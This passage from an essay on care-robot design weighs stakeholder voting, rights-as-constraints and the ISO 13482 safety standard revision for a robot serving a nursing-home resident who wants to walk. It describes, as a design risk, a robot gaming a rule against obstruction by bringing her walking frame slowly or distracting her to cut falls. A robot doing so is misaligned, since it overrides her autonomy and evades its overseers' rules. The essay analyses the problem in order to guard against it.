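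Giving the resident's vote more weight avoids the cycle only by letting her decide. If her vote counts double, staying seated and walking alone tie at two votes each. If it counts for more than double, she wins every comparison. This may well be the right result when the question is whether she may walk, but it makes the vote unnecessary. Voting is better suited to shared matters, such as whether the robot may play music in the lounge.

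### Rights as constraints

A care home could instead treat some of her rights as constraints that the robot may not break, however many falls that would prevent. Federal rules in the United States, for example, protect nursing home residents from physical restraints used for discipline or convenience. The developer could set a limit of zero on the number of times the robot blocks her path, withholds her walking frame or refuses to call for help. The robot could still earn reward for reducing falls by clearing the floor, switching on lights and walking beside her.

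This protects her better than a vote would, but only against the tricks on the list. The robot could still discourage her in ways the list doesn't cover, such as bringing the frame slowly or beginning an interesting story whenever she reaches for it. Banning all discouragement would go too far, because it would stop the robot from warning her about ice on the path. The home would also need to record how often she walks, though a decline could have other causes, such as illness.

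For walking, the methods work best together. Rights can rule out obstructing the resident, residents and staff can help design the options, and the resident can choose among them, with a proxy making only the decisions she can't make herself. Her family and the provider would still influence the robot, but they couldn't restrict her walks to improve the safety record.

### The safety standard for care robots

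ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for robots that work close to people outside factories. The 2014 edition was written for "personal care robots", while the revision covers "service robots", according to *Robotics* (2024) from DIN, the German standards body. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a wider scope that includes personal, professional and commercial uses. The revision's final draft entered the approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to DPS, Albania's standards body, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026.

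The revision includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and information on the reliability of safety functions. It excludes industrial and medical robots. An earlier draft also contained no requirements for carrying people, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024). The medical exclusion could matter for a robot that manages medicines, because the rules that apply may depend on what its manufacturer says it is for.

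ISO's summary of the revision mentions hazards and contact but not whose goals a robot should serve. Machinery and liability law, which also apply to many care robots, likewise focus on harm. A safety inspector might well prefer the robot that keeps the resident in her chair to the one that walks with her to the garden, because the first robot never touches her and there are fewer falls to report.
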